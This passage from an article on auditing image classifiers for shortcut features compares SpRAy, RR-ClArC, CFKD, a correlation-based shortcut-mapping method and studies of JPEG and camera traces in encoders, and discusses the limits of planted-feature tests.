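The networks often depended almost entirely on the irrelevant feature. In the simplest task, the network classified a small square as dark or bright, and the irrelevant feature was the brightness of the background. The network was 97.5% accurate on the validation images. On a test set in which the background no longer predicted the answer, its accuracy was 51.1% overall and 1.8% in its worst group.

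SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, was the only discovery method in the study. A successful run should separate the 20 exceptions from the other images. The results for the symmetric versions were:

| Task | Irrelevant feature | Exceptions in the data | Images marked as exceptions | Correctly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Background brightness | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 20 | 42 | 13 |
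| Tumour or healthy tissue (tumour images only) | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Blond or not | Gender | 20 | No usable groups | – |

SpRAy worked reliably only for the squares. Its unreliability on the watermarks is surprising, since its first well-known success was finding a tag in the corner of horse photographs. However, the horse tag was either present or absent, whereas every face had a watermark and only its opacity varied.

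Even these results are optimistic. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions and drew the groups by hand, after trying many settings. They knew what they were looking for, and they doubt that a tester who didn't could repeat their results.

However, the scores count every unplanned discovery as a mistake. SpRAy separated out a few tissue images with a black bar along one side. The bar appeared only in images of healthy tissue, so the network may have used it. Among the faces, SpRAy often grouped images by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender had no labels to check either feature and did not investigate further.

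They also tested five ways of repairing the networks. These results bear on discovery because most repair methods need labels for the irrelevant feature, and bad labels should make a repair worse. RR-ClArC, for example, retrains the network with a penalty for reacting to the feature's concept vector. CFKD needs no such labels. It edits images until the network changes its answer, a teacher decides whether the true class has changed, and the network trains on the edits for which it has not. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and feature:

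| Task | No repair | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy's labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 78.6% | – | 87.2% |
| Tumours, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD was the best method on six of the nine datasets, which suggests that its edits often changed the planted feature. It did not help on the asymmetric tumour data, where a simple method that retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set did best, with 81.8%. Bender is one of CFKD's developers. The teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data, and a tester would have to use an expert instead.

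SpRAy's labels made RR-ClArC much worse for smiles, as expected, but unexpectedly made it better for squares. This is probably because the researchers had to choose among repaired networks using a validation set with only two images in each rare group. A single successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the labels used for it were correct.

### Mapping a dependence that someone already suspects

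*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method for finding where in an image a suspected feature acts. The location may vary between images, so the method looks for several recurring patterns instead of averaging everything into one map.

Take a network that detects fluid around the lungs, trained on X-rays in which 90% of the patients with fluid were women and 90% of those without it were men. The method needs two more networks, both trained on balanced data. A reference network does the same task, and an attribute network predicts the patient's sex. The method makes a heatmap from each network, divides it into a grid and ranks the regions. It then calculates

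$$\rho = \text{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\ r_{v|w}\big)$$

where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are the rankings from the tested, attribute and reference networks. The term $r_{u|w}$ is the part of $u$ that a linear prediction from $w$ doesn't explain, and $r_{v|w}$ is the same for $v$. A high $\rho$ means that the tested network pays unexpected attention to the regions that reveal the patient's sex. The method records how much each region adds to $\rho$ and sorts the resulting maps into, typically, eight groups. For the X-rays, the shortcut maps centred on the shadow of the breasts and the areas below the lungs.

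Achara and colleagues tested the maps by weakening the network's activations in the shortcut regions and strengthening them in the regions that matter for the task. If the maps are right, accuracy should become more equal across the four combinations of label and attribute. The table shows the gap between the best and worst groups in percentage points, with the standard deviation over separately trained networks:

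| Images and attribute | ResNet50, gap | Reduction | Vision transformer, gap | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, gender | 27.6 | 7.7 ± 5.0 | 23.7 | 4.0 ± 4.4 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 41.4 | 0.1 ± 4.5 | 36.9 | 12.8 ± 7.6 |
| Waterbirds, background | 24.2 | 5.4 ± 1.5 | 41.6 | 9.7 ± 0.4 |
| Tumours, medical centre | 39.8 | 3.5 ± 1.6 | 31.6 | 3.1 ± 0.9 |
| Skin lesions, source of the image | 25.0 | 1.0 ± 2.7 | 38.2 | 7.4 ± 5.8 |

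The gap shrank consistently for the birds and the tumours, although most of it remained. Shuffling the shortcut maps as a control helped little or did harm. But this control only weakened activations, while the real intervention also strengthened the task regions, so the strengthening alone could explain part of the gain.

A region adds to $\rho$ if both networks rank it higher than the reference predicts or if both rank it lower, so a bright region on the map could be one that the tested network neglects.

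This method can't discover an unknown feature, because someone has to name the attribute and label it in the training images. Achara and colleagues suggest using slice discovery to propose candidates first. The method also doesn't work well for features that have no specific location in the image. Weakening the shortcut regions did not reliably help for tumours and skin lesions, where images from different sources differ in staining, colour and resolution across the whole image.

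### Traces of the camera

Some features are spread over the whole image and nearly impossible to see. A camera's lens and settings leave faint patterns in the pixels, and so does JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined why image encoders such as CLIP respond to these patterns.

The subject of a photograph may predict how someone took and saved it. Among 40 million captioned web images, photographs of football had longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. In the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, the association between class and JPEG settings was 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. An encoder might still learn to use this weak association.

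To test this, the researchers combined 11 levels of JPEG quality with 2 ways of storing colour to get 22 settings, and assigned one to each ImageNet class. They recompressed a chosen share of each class's training images with its assigned setting and the rest with randomly chosen settings. They trained a new network for each share, from 0% to 100%.

They then measured how much compression interfered with recognising the subject. They classified each test image by finding the training images whose lists of numbers from the encoder were most similar to its own. In one version, only training images of the right class had the same compression as the test image, and in the other, only those of the wrong classes did. The interference was the drop in accuracy from the first version to the second, so a drop from 75% to 65% would be 10 points. An encoder that ignored compression would score zero.

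The interference grew as the planted correlation became stronger. Because the researchers changed only how compression was distributed over the classes, this is good evidence that the correlation causes the dependence. Training on compression also made the network better at identifying other traces, including the make of the camera. A second experiment used natural correlations with camera settings. The researchers selected three sets of 6.4 million web images in which these correlations were weaker than usual, typical or stronger than usual. Networks trained on the set with the strongest correlations showed the most interference.

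The evidence about ordinary ImageNet training is less direct. A network trained on the original images could identify JPEG settings better than one trained on randomly compressed images, which fits the explanation. But the random compression probably also exposed the second network to a wider variety of settings, which could have taught it to ignore them.

Methods that work through text would probably miss these traces, though Stojnić and colleagues did not test any discovery methods. SEFAR relies on a VLM to describe what changed between two images, and Bias-to-Text relies on captions. If two photographs differ only in compression, neither the description nor the caption is likely to mention it. An agent such as SAIA could in principle propose compression as a hypothesis and test it, but nothing visible in the high-scoring images would suggest it. Comparing error rates between images grouped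 by the camera data stored with each file would be a better way to find the traces.

These traces can also distort tests of other features. When an image model repaints a car, it may replace the camera's faint patterns with its own, and the network may react to the new patterns instead of the new colour. A placebo edit by the same model would reveal the problem. A pedestrian detector should ignore the traces, but they help a classifier that tells real photographs from generated ones.

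### From planted features to natural ones

Planting features lets researchers count how many a method misses, which is impossible with natural features. If a method misses a striped pattern that controls 85% of decisions, there is little reason to trust it to find subtler features. Success is harder to generalize to natural features, because researchers plant features that they can name, produce and switch on and off. They also tend to use simple images, and in SpotCheck every slice-discovery method did much worse on photographs than on pictures of shapes.

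Natural features also occur together. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit in a translation model that responds to doctors, in data where every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. That data can't show whether the unit stands for "doctor" or "male". Experimenters know which feature they added in a planted test, but there is no such ground truth for YOLOv8's crosswalks.

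In Delzer and Bender's test with ovarian follicles, the network had to judge how mature a follicle was from its layers of cells, but mature follicles also tend to be larger. The researchers did not create this correlation, but they knew about it and had labels for size. SpRAy correctly labeled 76% and 63% of the images it placed in the two rarer groups, which was better than its result with the watermark but much worse than its result with the squares.

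A planted test also can't establish what share of a method's findings will be true on a natural network, because it doesn't measure how many candidate features affect that network. Suppose a method finds 80% of planted features and wrongly reports 10% of harmless ones, and that these rates hold on a natural network. If 50 of 1,000 candidate features affect the network, the method will report 40 real features and 95 false ones, so 30% of its findings will be true. If 300 do, it will report 240 real features and 70 false ones, so 77% will be true.

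The strength of the correlation is easier to deal with because researchers can vary it. It doesn't always matter much, and ConceptScope's precision on NICO++ was almost the same for correlations of 75% and 95%. A tester could check whether it matters for the driving network by retraining the network on images in which the car's colour predicts its distance 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. After confirming that each retrained network uses colour, the tester would run the discovery method on it. If the method finds colour only at 90%, then finding nothing in the original network is little evidence against a weaker dependence.
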